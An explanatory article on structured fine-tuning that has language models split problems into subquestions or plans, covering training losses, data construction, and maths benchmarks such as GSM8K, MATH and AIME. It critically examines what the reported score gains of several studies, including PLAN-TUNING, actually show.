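# Multi-step reasoning gains from structured fine-tuning: how to judge what the test scores show

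## What structured fine-tuning is and how reasoning tests are scored

A language model is a program that continues text. Structured fine-tuning trains a model further, after its general training, on example answers that follow a set form, splitting the problem into parts, steps or a plan before giving the result. This splitting is called decomposition. The text a model writes between the question and its final answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. After structured fine-tuning, models often score higher on tests of multi-step reasoning, most of which are collections of mathematics problems. Researchers tend to report the higher scores as an improvement in reasoning. Whether reasoning has improved depends on what the training does to the model and what the tests measure.

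### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). They then adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts each token well from the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the label.

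Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of questions paired with example answers. For a question *x* and an example answer *y* of *n* tokens, the loss, which training tries to make small, has the following form in the textbook by Xiao and Zhu (2026), *Foundations of Large Language Models*:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

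θ stands for the model's parameters, and each term contains the probability the model gives to the next token of the example answer, given the question and the preceding answer tokens. The sum is the negative log-probability of the whole example answer. Tokens the model considered less likely add more to the loss. For example, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. The question's tokens add nothing because the trainers set their weight to zero.

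When the example contains reasoning, *y* consists of a trace *r* followed by a final answer *a*, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The loss has two parts, −log p(*r* | *x*) for the trace and −log p(*a* | *x*, *r*) for the answer. If the trace runs to 200 tokens and the answer to one, 200 of the 201 terms concern the trace. None of these terms measures whether a step is true. If an example contains an arithmetic error, the model lowers its loss by reproducing it. Yu and colleagues write that training on long traces captures "genuine problem-solving mechanics" and not just surface correlations. They make this claim alongside the formula, but the formula does not imply it, because any internal process that predicts the example's tokens lowers the loss.

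During training, the model predicts the final answer from the example's trace, but in a test it has to work from the trace it has just written, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Xiao and Zhu describe how a small mistake can lead a model into a situation its training examples never covered, from which it may not recover.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a scorer gives each one a reward (say 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise), and training makes the better ones more likely. Many current reasoning models have gone through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Xiao and Zhu credit the success of many powerful ones to large-scale reinforcement learning. The score of such a model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

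### One problem, three training targets

Take a short word problem. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. How many rolls remain? A trainer could pair it with any of these example answers:

| Target | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 9 |
| Worked steps | The baker makes 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. After the sale, 24 − 15 = 9 rolls remain. The answer is 9. |
| Subproblems first | We need to know: (1) How many rolls does the baker make? (2) How many remain after the sale? (1) 4 × 6 = 24. (2) 24 − 15 = 9. The answer is 9. |

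With the answer-only target, the model must produce "9" straight from the question, so it has to do both the multiplication and the subtraction before it writes anything. With the worked steps, it writes 24 first and can then use that number when it predicts the result of the subtraction. The last target adds a list of questions that the model must write before it calculates anything, so it has to predict from the problem alone how somebody would break it down. The loss is the same whether the model does this by working out how the quantities depend on each other or by repeating a breakdown that fits nearly all word problems about selling things.

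An early experiment shows that the choice of training target can matter a lot. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on full written solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, found a smaller benefit on harder problems. Training on solutions raised accuracy by a relative 10% over training on answers alone, which is less than one percentage point because their models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The models also did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering than when they answered at once. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that their models could make use of correct solutions but not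 yet of the ones they wrote themselves.

### From prompting to training: the history

The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that before chain-of-thought prompting, researchers had used "scratchpads" of intermediate computations in both fine-tuning and prompts. In 2022, researchers found that very large models could work through problems in steps without extra training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question, and the largest models more than doubled their scores on grade-school problems. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step"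 is enough to make a model write out its steps, without any examples.

Least-to-most prompting adds a list of subproblems to step-by-step solutions. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model first break a problem into easier questions and then answer them in order, each with the earlier answers in view. For grade-school mathematics, they merged the two stages into a single prompt and compared it with an otherwise identical prompt without the decomposition. Accuracy rose from 60.87% with plain steps to 62.39% with subproblems first, a gain of 1.5 percentage points, or 2.5% in relative terms. On problems that take five or more steps, accuracy rose from 39.07% to 45.23%, but on two-step problems it fell from 76.68% to 74.53%.

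Zhou and colleagues also found that the model could solve almost every problem it had failed once a person supplied the right decomposition, so the hard part was finding the decomposition. The prompts did not carry over well from one kind of problem to another. A prompt that showed how to break down word problems did not help with questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

Yu and colleagues say researchers moved from prompting to fine-tuning on traces because prompting has to be repeated at every use and gives unstable results. Fine-tuning puts the habit of writing out steps into the model's parameters. But large models could already write useful steps when prompted, which complicates any claim of a gain from such training.

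### The tests and how researchers mark them

A few tests recur in this research. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues had people write the problems and estimated that fewer than 2% contain serious errors. MATH contains problems from American school competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. MATH-500 is a subset of the MATH test questions that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used to test their models in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They described the subset as representative.

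AMC and AIME are maths competitions, and students qualify for the AIME by doing well in the AMC. MATH includes old problems from both, so a model fine-tuned on its 7,500 training problems has trained on past competition problems. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) goes up to international olympiad level and adds physics. GPQA Diamond instead has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

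| Test | Questions | Form of the answer | Weight of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | a number | 0.08 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | a number or expression in a marked box | 0.02 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | as in MATH | 0.2 points |
| AIME | 30 a year | a whole number from 0 to 999 | 3.3 points |
| AMC | 25 per paper | one of five options | 4 points |
| OlympiadBench | 8,476, of which 1,748 are proofs | a number, expression, equation, interval or tuple | depends on the subset |
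| GPQA Diamond | 198 | one of four options | 0.5 points |

The last column shows how many percentage points each correct answer adds to the score. On a single year's AIME, a model that gains 10 points has solved three more problems.

In OlympiadBench, 57% of the problems come with images and three quarters are in Chinese, so a score for a text-only model tested in English must be based on a much smaller selection. For GPQA, the often-quoted scores of 65% for human experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access are for the full set of 448 questions, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains. Neither is a fair comparison for the Diamond questions, which are the ones that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Random guessing would score 25%.

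The best models already score close to the maximum on some of these tests. In early 2024, He et al. cited a score of 97.0% for GPT-4 on GSM8K, so only a fairly weak model can still show a large gain on that test. Xiao and Zhu describe near-perfect scores on tests that seemed extremely difficult a year or two earlier.

A program marks the answers. For MATH, it applies rules to even out differences in notation, such as 0.5 and 1/2, then compares the boxed answer at the end of the solution with the reference answer. For OlympiadBench, it allows numbers a tiny margin of error, and it compares algebraic expressions by subtracting one from the other and checking that the difference is zero. He et al. excluded proof problems from this procedure because they knew of no accurate way to mark them automatically. A model that works out the right number but doesn't box it can score nothing on MATH, so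 a fine-tuned model that has learned to use the box will gain points for doing so.

The marking program scores only the final answer, not the steps. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a model solving 2*x* + 4 = 10 whose steps take half of 10 to get *x* = 5, then subtract 2 to get *x* = 3. The model gets the point because the answer is right, even though the reasoning is wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which LaMDA, a Google model, had reached the correct answer to a GSM8K problem, and found that two had done so by coincidence. They also read 50 traces with wrong answers and judged 46% of them correct apart from a minor mistake. For that model on that test, a point usually did reflect sound steps, and the marking was more often too harsh than too generous. However, the sample is small and the model dates from 2022. Lucky correct answers are bound to be more common on tests with four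 options per question, such as GPQA.

### Three readings of a higher score

Suppose a model correctly answers 200 of the 500 questions in MATH-500 before structured fine-tuning and 250 after it. The model may have gained a general skill in breaking problems into steps. It may instead have already had that skill, and the training made it use the skill without being asked, which is called elicitation. Or it may have adapted to this particular test by learning its boxed answer format, usual topics and stock phrasing, perhaps even the questions themselves.

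There is some evidence for each explanation. Training by prediction can produce a general rule. Xiao and Zhu recount experiments in which a small network first memorized sums in modular arithmetic but failed on almost all new ones, then suddenly solved those too after much longer training. However, the network learned only one narrow operation, with far more repetition than fine-tuning normally involves. For elicitation, they cite a model of 65 billion parameters that became competitive at following instructions after about 1,000 well-chosen examples. These were too few to have taught it much that was new, though following instructions is easier to elicit than solving olympiad problems. For adaptation, they describe models that solved block-stacking puzzles but did drastically worse when nonsense words replaced the names of the blocks and moves, although the logic stayed the same.

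The readings can all be partly true. Of the 50 extra answers, 15 might come from the box, 25 from problems the old model would have solved if the prompt had asked for steps, and 10 from problems it could not have solved. The score is 50% whatever the mixture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) similarly cautions that when an experiment alters a model's internal activity, a change in its test results does not by itself show that the altered part carries a genuine reasoning mechanism.

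A test can provide evidence about whether a model does "genuine reasoning" only if that claim is defined clearly enough to rule out some results. Xiao and Zhu point out that whether language models reason depends on the definition. Models sometimes reason in the sense of breaking a problem down, applying rules and reaching a correct conclusion, but they clearly differ from people if reasoning means thinking exactly as people do.

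Each of the three readings can be tested. If the model has gained a general skill, it should keep its advantage on questions with new numbers or new wording and on questions written after the training ended, and some of that advantage should show up in other subjects. If the training only brought out an existing ability, the starting checkpoint (the model before fine-tuning) should come close to the new score with a good prompt, or find the same solutions somewhere among many attempts. If the gain comes from adaptation to the test's format, it should shrink as the questions differ more from that format.

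These predictions overlap, which limits what any one experiment can settle. Whether fine-tuning taught the model a new skill or made it use one it already had, the gains would remain when the numbers in the problems were changed. Only testing the starting checkpoint can distinguish the two. A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because a model may have learned a sound way to divide up algebra problems and still do no better on GPQA if it doesn't know the chemistry.

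## Building training examples that split a problem into parts

Developers build a structured training set in stages. They choose problems with known answers, then have people or a stronger model split each problem into parts and solve the parts. They discard the examples that look bad, put the rest into a fixed format and train on them. Yu and colleagues organize their survey of the field in a similar order. Choices at each stage can raise or lower a test score, so working out what caused a gain requires knowing how the developers made the examples.

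### Choosing the problems

Most projects start from problems with known answers, which developers later use to check the worked examples. GSM8K and MATH, with about 7,500 training problems each, are common sources. Developers who want more can have a model write new problems, but these lack trusted answers. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, had GPT-4o write extra problems and kept only those for which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same answer. Agreement makes an answer more likely to be right, but it also favours problems that are easy for both models.

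Training on easy problems may make a model worse at hard ones. In *Can Structured Templates Facilitate LLMs in Tackling Harder Tasks?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) had a model write variations on hard problems that kept the same solution method, then fine-tuned a small reasoning model on up to 100,000 of them. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell as they added data. GPT-4 compared 1,000 MATH problems with their variations and judged most of the variations much easier. With a fifth as much data from a collection of hard problems, accuracy was 30.48%. Yang and colleagues call this a "Scaling Law by Difficulty", but the evidence for it is weak. The starting checkpoint scored 28.30%, so the gain from hard problems was less than one AIME question. They also report 30.48% as the score of their complete method, which adds solution templates and reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much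 of the gain came from difficulty.

Other researchers select problems directly by difficulty. *AgentMath* (2025) used a model to grade each problem from 0 to 10 and kept those above 5. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) ran the starting checkpoint 16 times on each problem and kept problems with between 1 and 15 correct attempts. That rule suits reinforcement learning, where a problem gives no useful signal if all attempts fail or all succeed. In supervised fine-tuning, the hardest problems can stay in because a teacher can supply solutions the student would never have found.

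### Writing and solving the subproblems

People can split the problems by hand, but this is slow and the results can be incomplete. *Chain-of-Questions Training with Latent Answers for Robust Multistep Question Answering* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2023) used human-written subquestions for DROP, a test of counting and arithmetic over short passages. The annotators had seen the questions but not the passages, so they could not answer their own subquestions. Zhu and colleagues had the model generate several sets of intermediate answers, then trained it on the set that made the known final answer most likely.

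The human decompositions covered 7,705 of the 77,400 training questions. A small model trained on those alone scored 46.6 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. A second model, trained on the human examples, then wrote decompositions for the remaining questions, and training on the full set raised the score to 74.4. The full set had ten times as many examples, so the gain suggests that more examples help, but it is little evidence of whether the human or the model decompositions are better.

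Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022), in *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, directly compared human-written steps with steps from a teacher model, GPT-3, by training the same small model on GSM8K solutions from each source. The small model scored 14.10% with the human-written steps and 12.85% with the GPT-3 steps. The main reason to use a teacher model instead is its low price. Tarasov and Shridhar (2024), in *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models*, spent about $100 and 12 hours to get three sets of subquestions for every GSM8K training problem, with answers and ratings.

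A teacher can also work backwards from a finished solution. Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, gave their teacher each problem's reference solution and asked for matching subquestions. This keeps the decomposition close to a correct solution, but the subquestions can reveal intermediate results. In one of their examples, 3 of 15 boots belong to Jake, and a subquestion about the probability of picking one of the other boots mentions that there are 12, so the solver no longer has to work that out. Tarasov and Shridhar told their teacher not to put the answers to earlier subquestions into later ones.

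### Discarding bad examples

The usual filter compares a solution's final answer with the known answer. When the two differed, Shridhar and colleagues discarded the solution and had the teacher model try again, up to three times. Tarasov and Shridhar labelled a set of subquestions "good" if ChatGPT reached the correct answer by working through them, and "bad" otherwise.

Such a filter drops the failures, which tilts the training set towards easier problems. In Tarasov and Shridhar's data, all three sets of subquestions led to the right answer for 54% of the problems, and none did for 18%. The problems in the second group were longer, averaging 269 characters against 218. Yu and colleagues describe a method, DART-Math, that works against this tilt by making more attempts at difficult problems.

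A bad decomposition can also pass. In the earlier example, a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 15, leaving 9.

| | Sound example | Faulty example |
|---|---|---|
| First subquestion | How many rolls does the baker make? 4 × 6 = 24 | How many rolls are on a tray? 6 |
| Second subquestion | How many remain? 24 − 15 = 9 | How many remain? 15 − 6 = 9 |
| Verdict of the filter | keep | keep |
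| Same method with 5 trays | 30 − 15 = 15, correct | 15 − 6 = 9, wrong |

The faulty example ignores the number of trays and gets 9 by coincidence. Adding a fifth tray would expose the mistake, but the filter checks only the original problem.

A similar problem appears in the prompt that Tarasov and Shridhar used to show ChatGPT how to answer subquestions. Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The first subquestion asks what the house cost, but the sample answer is $130,000, which includes the repairs. No subquestion asks for that total, although the last step needs it. The example would still pass a check of the final answer, because the $70,000 profit is correct.

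Tarasov and Shridhar fine-tuned three small models to write subquestions, then had four larger models answer them. Average accuracy was 28.3% after training on all the sets of subquestions and 29.1% after training on only the good ones. This small gain is hard to attribute to the filtering, because the filtered training started from models already fine-tuned on all the sets and so gave them more training. The effect also depended on which model answered, so subquestions that suit one model may not suit another. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 53.2% with ChatGPT, which had produced the labels, but fell from 26.5% to 25.9% with Mistral 7B.

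Tarasov and Shridhar also asked ChatGPT to rate each subquestion three times. It called about 90% of them useful every time. Sets of subquestions with no negative rating led to the right answer 72% of the time, compared with 62% for sets with at least one, so the ratings were only slightly informative. Other researchers have trained models on deliberately corrupted traces to test how much harm faulty steps do.

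### Fixing the format and training

Developers usually mark the parts of an example with tags or special tokens, so that a program can find them and the student model learns where each part begins and ends. Some examples list subquestions, while PLAN-TUNING uses plans and Structured Thoughts uses "try" and "outcome" blocks.

A plan is short compared with the solution, so it contributes little to an ordinary loss. Yang and colleagues gave it extra weight. With *N* for the number of tokens in an example and ℓᵢ for the loss on token *i*, they trained on

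$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i \notin \text{plan}} \ell_i + w(t)\sum_{i \in \text{plan}} \ell_i\right), \qquad w(t) = w_0 - (w_0 - 1)\frac{t}{T}$$

Here *t* is the current training step, *T* is the total number of steps, and *w*₀ is the starting weight. Suppose *w*₀ is 5 and the plan takes up 30 of 1,000 tokens. The plan accounts for about 13% of the total weight at the start of training and 3% by the end, which is its share of the tokens.

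The position of the plan also matters, because a model can use only what it has already written. In the first stage of training, Yang and colleagues put the plan after the solution, where it could only summarize. In a later stage, they put the plan first. For that stage, they collected 10,000 traces for problems that were hard for the model and kept the 3,843 that followed the template and ended in the right answer.

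Developers then decide which parameters to train. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, uses fewer computing resources and leaves the original model fixed. Developers also decide whether to use one model for both splitting and solving problems or a separate model for each.

### Distilling subquestions into small models

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on text from a stronger one, the teacher. In 2022, Shridhar and colleagues used it to train students on subquestions. Their teacher was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Their students were versions of GPT-2, and those tested on GSM8K had 124 to 774 million parameters. In the training examples for GSM8K, people had written the solution steps and GPT-3 had added a subquestion to each.

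In one arrangement, a single student model wrote subquestions and answers in turn. In the other, one student wrote all the subquestions from the problem alone, and a second answered them one by one, with the earlier answers included in its input. The baseline was a student trained on the same human-written steps without subquestions.

| GPT-2 student, accuracy on GSM8K | Answer only | Steps, no subquestions | Subquestions, one student | Subquestions, two students |
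|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 1.45% | 5.05% | 5.10% | 5.98% |
| 355 million | 2.90% | 7.88% | 7.90% | 11.57% |
| 774 million | 4.62% | 14.10% | 13.25% | 17.89% |

Adding subquestions to the training text barely changed the scores of single students, and the largest student scored slightly lower with them. Scores rose when a second student was added, which also doubled the number of parameters. Shridhar and colleagues did not test a pair of students without subquestions, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from decomposition and how much from the extra model. A single 774-million-parameter student trained on plain steps scored 14.10%, higher than the 11.57% scored by a pair of 355-million-parameter students with a similar total size.

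Their headline gain on GSM8K, "up to 38%", comes from another condition, in which the teacher's subquestions were available during the test. With that help, the mid-sized student model scored 12.74%, against the baseline's 7.88%. The 38% is the difference divided by the higher score. Dividing by the baseline, as is usual, gives 62%.

Splitting the problem was hard for the students. The largest one wrote the right number of subquestions for only 42% of problems. Giving it the equations from the solution as well raised this to 80%, so Shridhar and colleagues trained a further model to predict the equations. The benefit also did not hold on every test. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the largest student scored 23.60% with plain GPT-3 steps and 18.14% with subquestions and two students. These models are very small by current standards, and the results are useful mainly as an early example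 of how much the measured benefit depends on the comparison.

### Training one model to split problems for another

In 2023, Juneja and colleagues took the separation further. They trained only the decomposer, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model that splits the problem, and left the solver unchanged. The solver first attempts the problem, and the decomposer then writes subquestions based on the problem and that attempt. The solver answers these in order and tries the original problem again with all of that text in its context.

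The decomposer's training began with supervised fine-tuning on 7,000 examples and continued with reinforcement learning. Its reward had five parts, and only one was whether the final answer was correct. The others measured:

- how many of the names and numbers in the problem the subquestions covered
- whether the solver's answers matched what the subquestions asked for
- whether the operations came in the same order as in the reference solution
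- whether the solver's reasoning had moved closer to that solution

These extra terms would penalize the faulty baker example, which leaves out the number of trays and the multiplication. But they also penalize a correct solution whose steps differ from the reference.

With GPT-3.5 as the solver, accuracy on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, rose from 41.6% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 54.5% with subquestions from the trained decomposer. When GPT-3.5 wrote the subquestions itself, accuracy was only 45.4%, which is good evidence that training the decomposer helped. Accuracy was still 53.2% when the decomposer could not see the solver's first attempt. On physics exam questions from a set outside the training data, the score rose from 10.4% to 22.4%, compared with 9.6% for random guessing.

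Juneja and colleagues also concluded that fine-tuning the decomposer works much better than fine-tuning the solver, but the evidence is thin. They could fine-tune only the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA as a solver, and on AQuA it scored 19.4%, compared with 22.0% for the untuned version with a decomposer. Both scores are close to the 20% or so expected from guessing, since AQuA questions have five options.

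Wang, Sabanis and colleagues (2025), in *One More Question is Enough*, applied a similar design to financial questions and called it Expert Question Decomposition. They fine-tuned an adapter for Llama 3.1-8B on 3,073 financial dialogues by experts, using only the questions and leaving out the answers. Next came reinforcement learning on 6,250 questions from a test called FinQA. The solver answered each question with and without the decomposer's help, and the reward depended on both results:

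| Without help | With help | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | +2 |
| right | right | +1 |
| wrong | wrong | −1 |
| right | wrong | −2 |

This reward measures whether the subquestions changed the outcome, which a simple check of the final answer misses. The model wrote 15 subquestions per problem before any training, 6.2 after the supervised stage and 1.2 after both stages, even though nothing in the reward favours short output. The finished system usually adds a single hint rather than splitting the problem into parts. It did better than either stage alone, so a full list of parts was not the most useful help for this solver.

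Wang and colleagues tested six solvers on four financial tests. The averages were:

| Solver | Direct answer | With the decomposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 47.1% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 53.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| FinMA (a finance model) | 17.4% | 16.4% |
| o3-mini (a reasoning model) | 67.9% | 59.1% |

The large gain for GPT-3.5-turbo comes mostly from FinQA, where its score rose from 28.4% to 55.1%. On the other three tests it gained 2.5 points on average. Across the four solvers that improved, the gain was also largest on FinQA, at 9.5 points, compared with 0.8 to 3.6 on the other tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to FinQA's harder, multi-step questions. But they also took the training questions for the reinforcement learning from FinQA, which could explain the pattern equally well.

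Direct answering is an easy baseline to beat. Wang and colleagues also tried a plain step-by-step instruction on two of the tests. Llama averaged 54.7% with that instruction and 54.5% with the trained decomposer. GPT-4o did clearly better with the decomposer, at 62.8% compared with 55.9% for the instruction.

Wang and colleagues treat the drop for o3-mini as a limitation of that model, citing OpenAI's advice to give its reasoning models simple prompts. But most leading models now reason at length before they answer, so o3-mini's result is the most relevant one in the table for anyone considering such a decomposer today. It is only one model, and more than half of its drop comes from a single test, but its score fell on all four. Researchers have continued to work on separate decomposers with reasoning models. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement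 Learning* (2026), a trained decomposer writes subquestions but no solution steps, and passes the list to the model that does the reasoning.

### Long traces without a template

Many developers now train student models on traces from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, without imposing a template. These traces often run to thousands of tokens. The training examples for *AgentMath*, which include calls to a code tool, average 16,900 tokens.

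Long traces include steps that split a problem into parts, but these steps have no fixed place. Xiong and colleagues print a trace from a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The task is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model splits this into two conditions, that the number must end in 0 and that its digits must add up to a multiple of 3. It finds 2220, checks that 2220 ÷ 30 = 74, and looks for smaller candidates. It miscounts 2220 as having three digits, then corrects itself. It then repeats for pages that 2220 is the smallest, without stopping to give an answer.

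A model that writes a long trace can try one breakdown, find a contradiction and start again, which a model that has to list its subquestions first cannot do. Training a student on such traces gives it examples of recovering from mistakes, which short, clean solutions never include, and this should reduce the exposure bias described earlier. However, the student also learns to reproduce wrong turns and repetition. Filtering becomes harder because removing every trace with a false step would remove the examples of recovery. *AgentMath* produced such examples deliberately by taking 30,000 cases in which the model's code had failed, having a teacher write corrections, and keeping the 14,000 that worked.

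### Training the plan and its execution separately

Xiong and colleagues added structure to long reasoning traces after the traces had been generated. They drew four solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for each of about 20,200 problems in mathematics, science and logic, which gave them roughly 80,000 traces. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, split each trace into steps wherever the immediate objective changed. It gave each step a subgoal of at most 30 words, a short summary, and a label such as planning, calculation, verification or backtracking. Four solutions per problem would make about 80,800 traces, so the filtering they report can have removed only about 1% unless they drew extra samples.

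They then trained three components. They fully fine-tuned the executor on the detailed steps, then froze it and trained a LoRA adapter on the labels and subgoals to serve as the planner. They also trained a separate half-billion-parameter model to write the summaries. At test time, the planner writes the next subgoal, the executor carries it out, and the summarizer condenses the result. This repeats until the problem is solved. The plan can change as results come in, unlike a list of subquestions written at the start.

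Xiong and colleagues followed supervised training with a form of preference training. The model wrote alternative next steps from the same point in a solution. For each step, the researchers had a model finish the solution eight times to estimate how often that step led to a correct final answer. They then trained the planner and executor to prefer the better step. This gives feedback on individual steps, although the final answer is still the only standard of correctness.

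The results for the smallest of their three models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, show how much each phase contributed:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 29.6% | 0.0% |
| Full plan first, then solution, supervised only | 60.8% | 2.0% |
| Multi-level, supervised only | 62.0% | 8.9% |
| Ordinary long traces, then reinforcement learning | 82.1% | 25.2% |
| Multi-level, then preference training | 86.1% | 31.2% |
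| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 83.9% | 28.9% |

Most of the multi-level model's advantage over the plan-first baseline appears only after preference training. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the model led by 1.2 points on MATH-500, about the size of the reported uncertainty, and by two questions on the AIME. The setup also favoured the multi-level model. Both methods used the same number of examples, but the baseline had a different teacher and trained only adapters, which Xiong and colleagues consider insufficient for learning detailed steps. They give no test scores for supervised training on the same traces without labels, so the table cannot show whether the structure helped in the supervised phase.

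An ablation, which removes one part of a system, tests the structure better. Without the planner, the finished model's executor had to write the subgoals itself, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.2% on MATH-500 and from 31.2% to 27.1% on the AIME. This suggests that the separate planner adds about 2 percentage points on MATH-500 and a little over one correct answer on the AIME.

The comparison with DeepSeek's distilled model also needs care. Xiong and colleagues copied that model's scores from DeepSeek's report and say that its training data may differ. They stress that their method used a tenth as much data for supervised fine-tuning, but their training problems came from the same collections as the tests, including the 4,500 MATH test problems outside MATH-500 and AIME papers from earlier years. Their model led by 2.2 points on MATH-500, 2.3 on the AIME, 3.8 on GPQA Diamond and 22 on BoardGameQA,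 a logic test with its own rules and answer labels. Much of the BoardGameQA lead probably came from practice on that test's training questions.

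## Choosing the baseline: what PLAN-TUNING's gains are measured against

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it can come from a good method or from a poor baseline. *PLAN-TUNING* (Parmar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and Arizona State University, shows how hard it can be to tell which. The researchers trained small models to plan before solving a problem, and these models scored up to 26 percentage points higher than models with ordinary fine-tuning. But the study gives no scores for the starting checkpoints, before either kind of fine-tuning.

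### How the method works

Parmar and colleagues took problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write five candidate plans for each. They instructed the model to write only a plan and not to solve the problem. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.7 so that the plans would differ.

Each plan then had to pass two checks. First, a model listed the constraints a valid solution must satisfy, and a verifier used this list to score the plan from −100 to 100. The verifier's prompt required "very strict standards" and capped scores at 95. For the second check, a model carried out each plan that scored at least 80 and had to reach the known final answer. The two checks left 6,586 of about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K and 10,000 of 12,000 from MATH. The 500 MATH problems set aside for testing are probably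 MATH-500, since 12,000 and 500 add up to the whole dataset.

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 83.32% on GSM8K after training on plans that had passed only the verifier, and 87.11% when the plans had also passed the answer check.

Parmar and colleagues tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. For a problem *x* with plan *τ*, worked steps *e* and final answer *y*, the losses are

$$L_{\text{joint}} = -\log p_\theta(\tau, e, y \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{plan}} = -\log p_\theta(\tau \mid x)$$

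PLAN-TUNING compares its joint and plan-only variants with a baseline model fine-tuned on ordinary worked steps and answers. In the joint variant, one model learns to write the plan, the steps and the answer. In the plan-only variant, the fine-tuned model writes only the plan, and the starting checkpoint, without fine-tuning, carries it out. The starting checkpoints were Qwen3-8B and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT.

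Parmar and colleagues do not say who wrote the baseline's worked steps. If these were the human solutions that come with GSM8K and MATH, the joint variant's examples differed from the baseline's both in containing plans and in being written by a stronger model, Gemini. Some of the joint variant's gain could then come from distilling Gemini's solutions rather than from planning.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, with two smaller models and only the GSM8K problems. The model made four attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned the reward

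$$r = R_{\text{plan}} + R_{\text{answer}}, \qquad R_{\text{plan}} \in [0, 1], \quad R_{\text{answer}} \in \{0, 2\}$$

Gemini rated how closely the plan matched the reference plan, and a correct answer earned 2. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If all four answers are correct and the plans earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the adjusted rewards are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. With a reward for the answer alone, all four would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The plan reward therefore lets the model learn from problems it always solves or always fails, but on those problems it learns to imitate Gemini's plans, because a different plan that works equally well earns less.

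### The reported scores

These are the results for supervised fine-tuning:

| Model and training set | Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Joint | Plan-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 81.43% | 86.20% | 86.35% |
| | OlympiadBench | 31.45% | 32.20% | 34.27% |
| | AIME | 28.62% | 32.27% | 33.98% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MATH | MATH | 65.40% | 74.20% | 83.80% |
| | OlympiadBench | 22.11% | 27.00% | 31.75% |
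| | AIME | 14.04% | 20.04% | 29.37% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 80.74% | 87.11% | 85.67% |
| | OlympiadBench | 28.78% | 30.27% | 30.12% |
| | AIME | 29.05% | 32.05% | 31.94% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | MATH | 53.20% | 73.80% | 79.40% |
| | OlympiadBench | 12.02% | 23.44% | 31.01% |
| | AIME | 5.57% | 19.08% | 31.51% |

Both variants beat ordinary fine-tuning in every row of the results table. With reinforcement learning, adding the plan reward raised GSM8K scores from 19.94% to 28.35% for Gemma-3-1B and from 84.27% to 86.57% for Qwen3-4B, but it lowered Qwen3-4B's AIME score from 17.68% to 15.22%.

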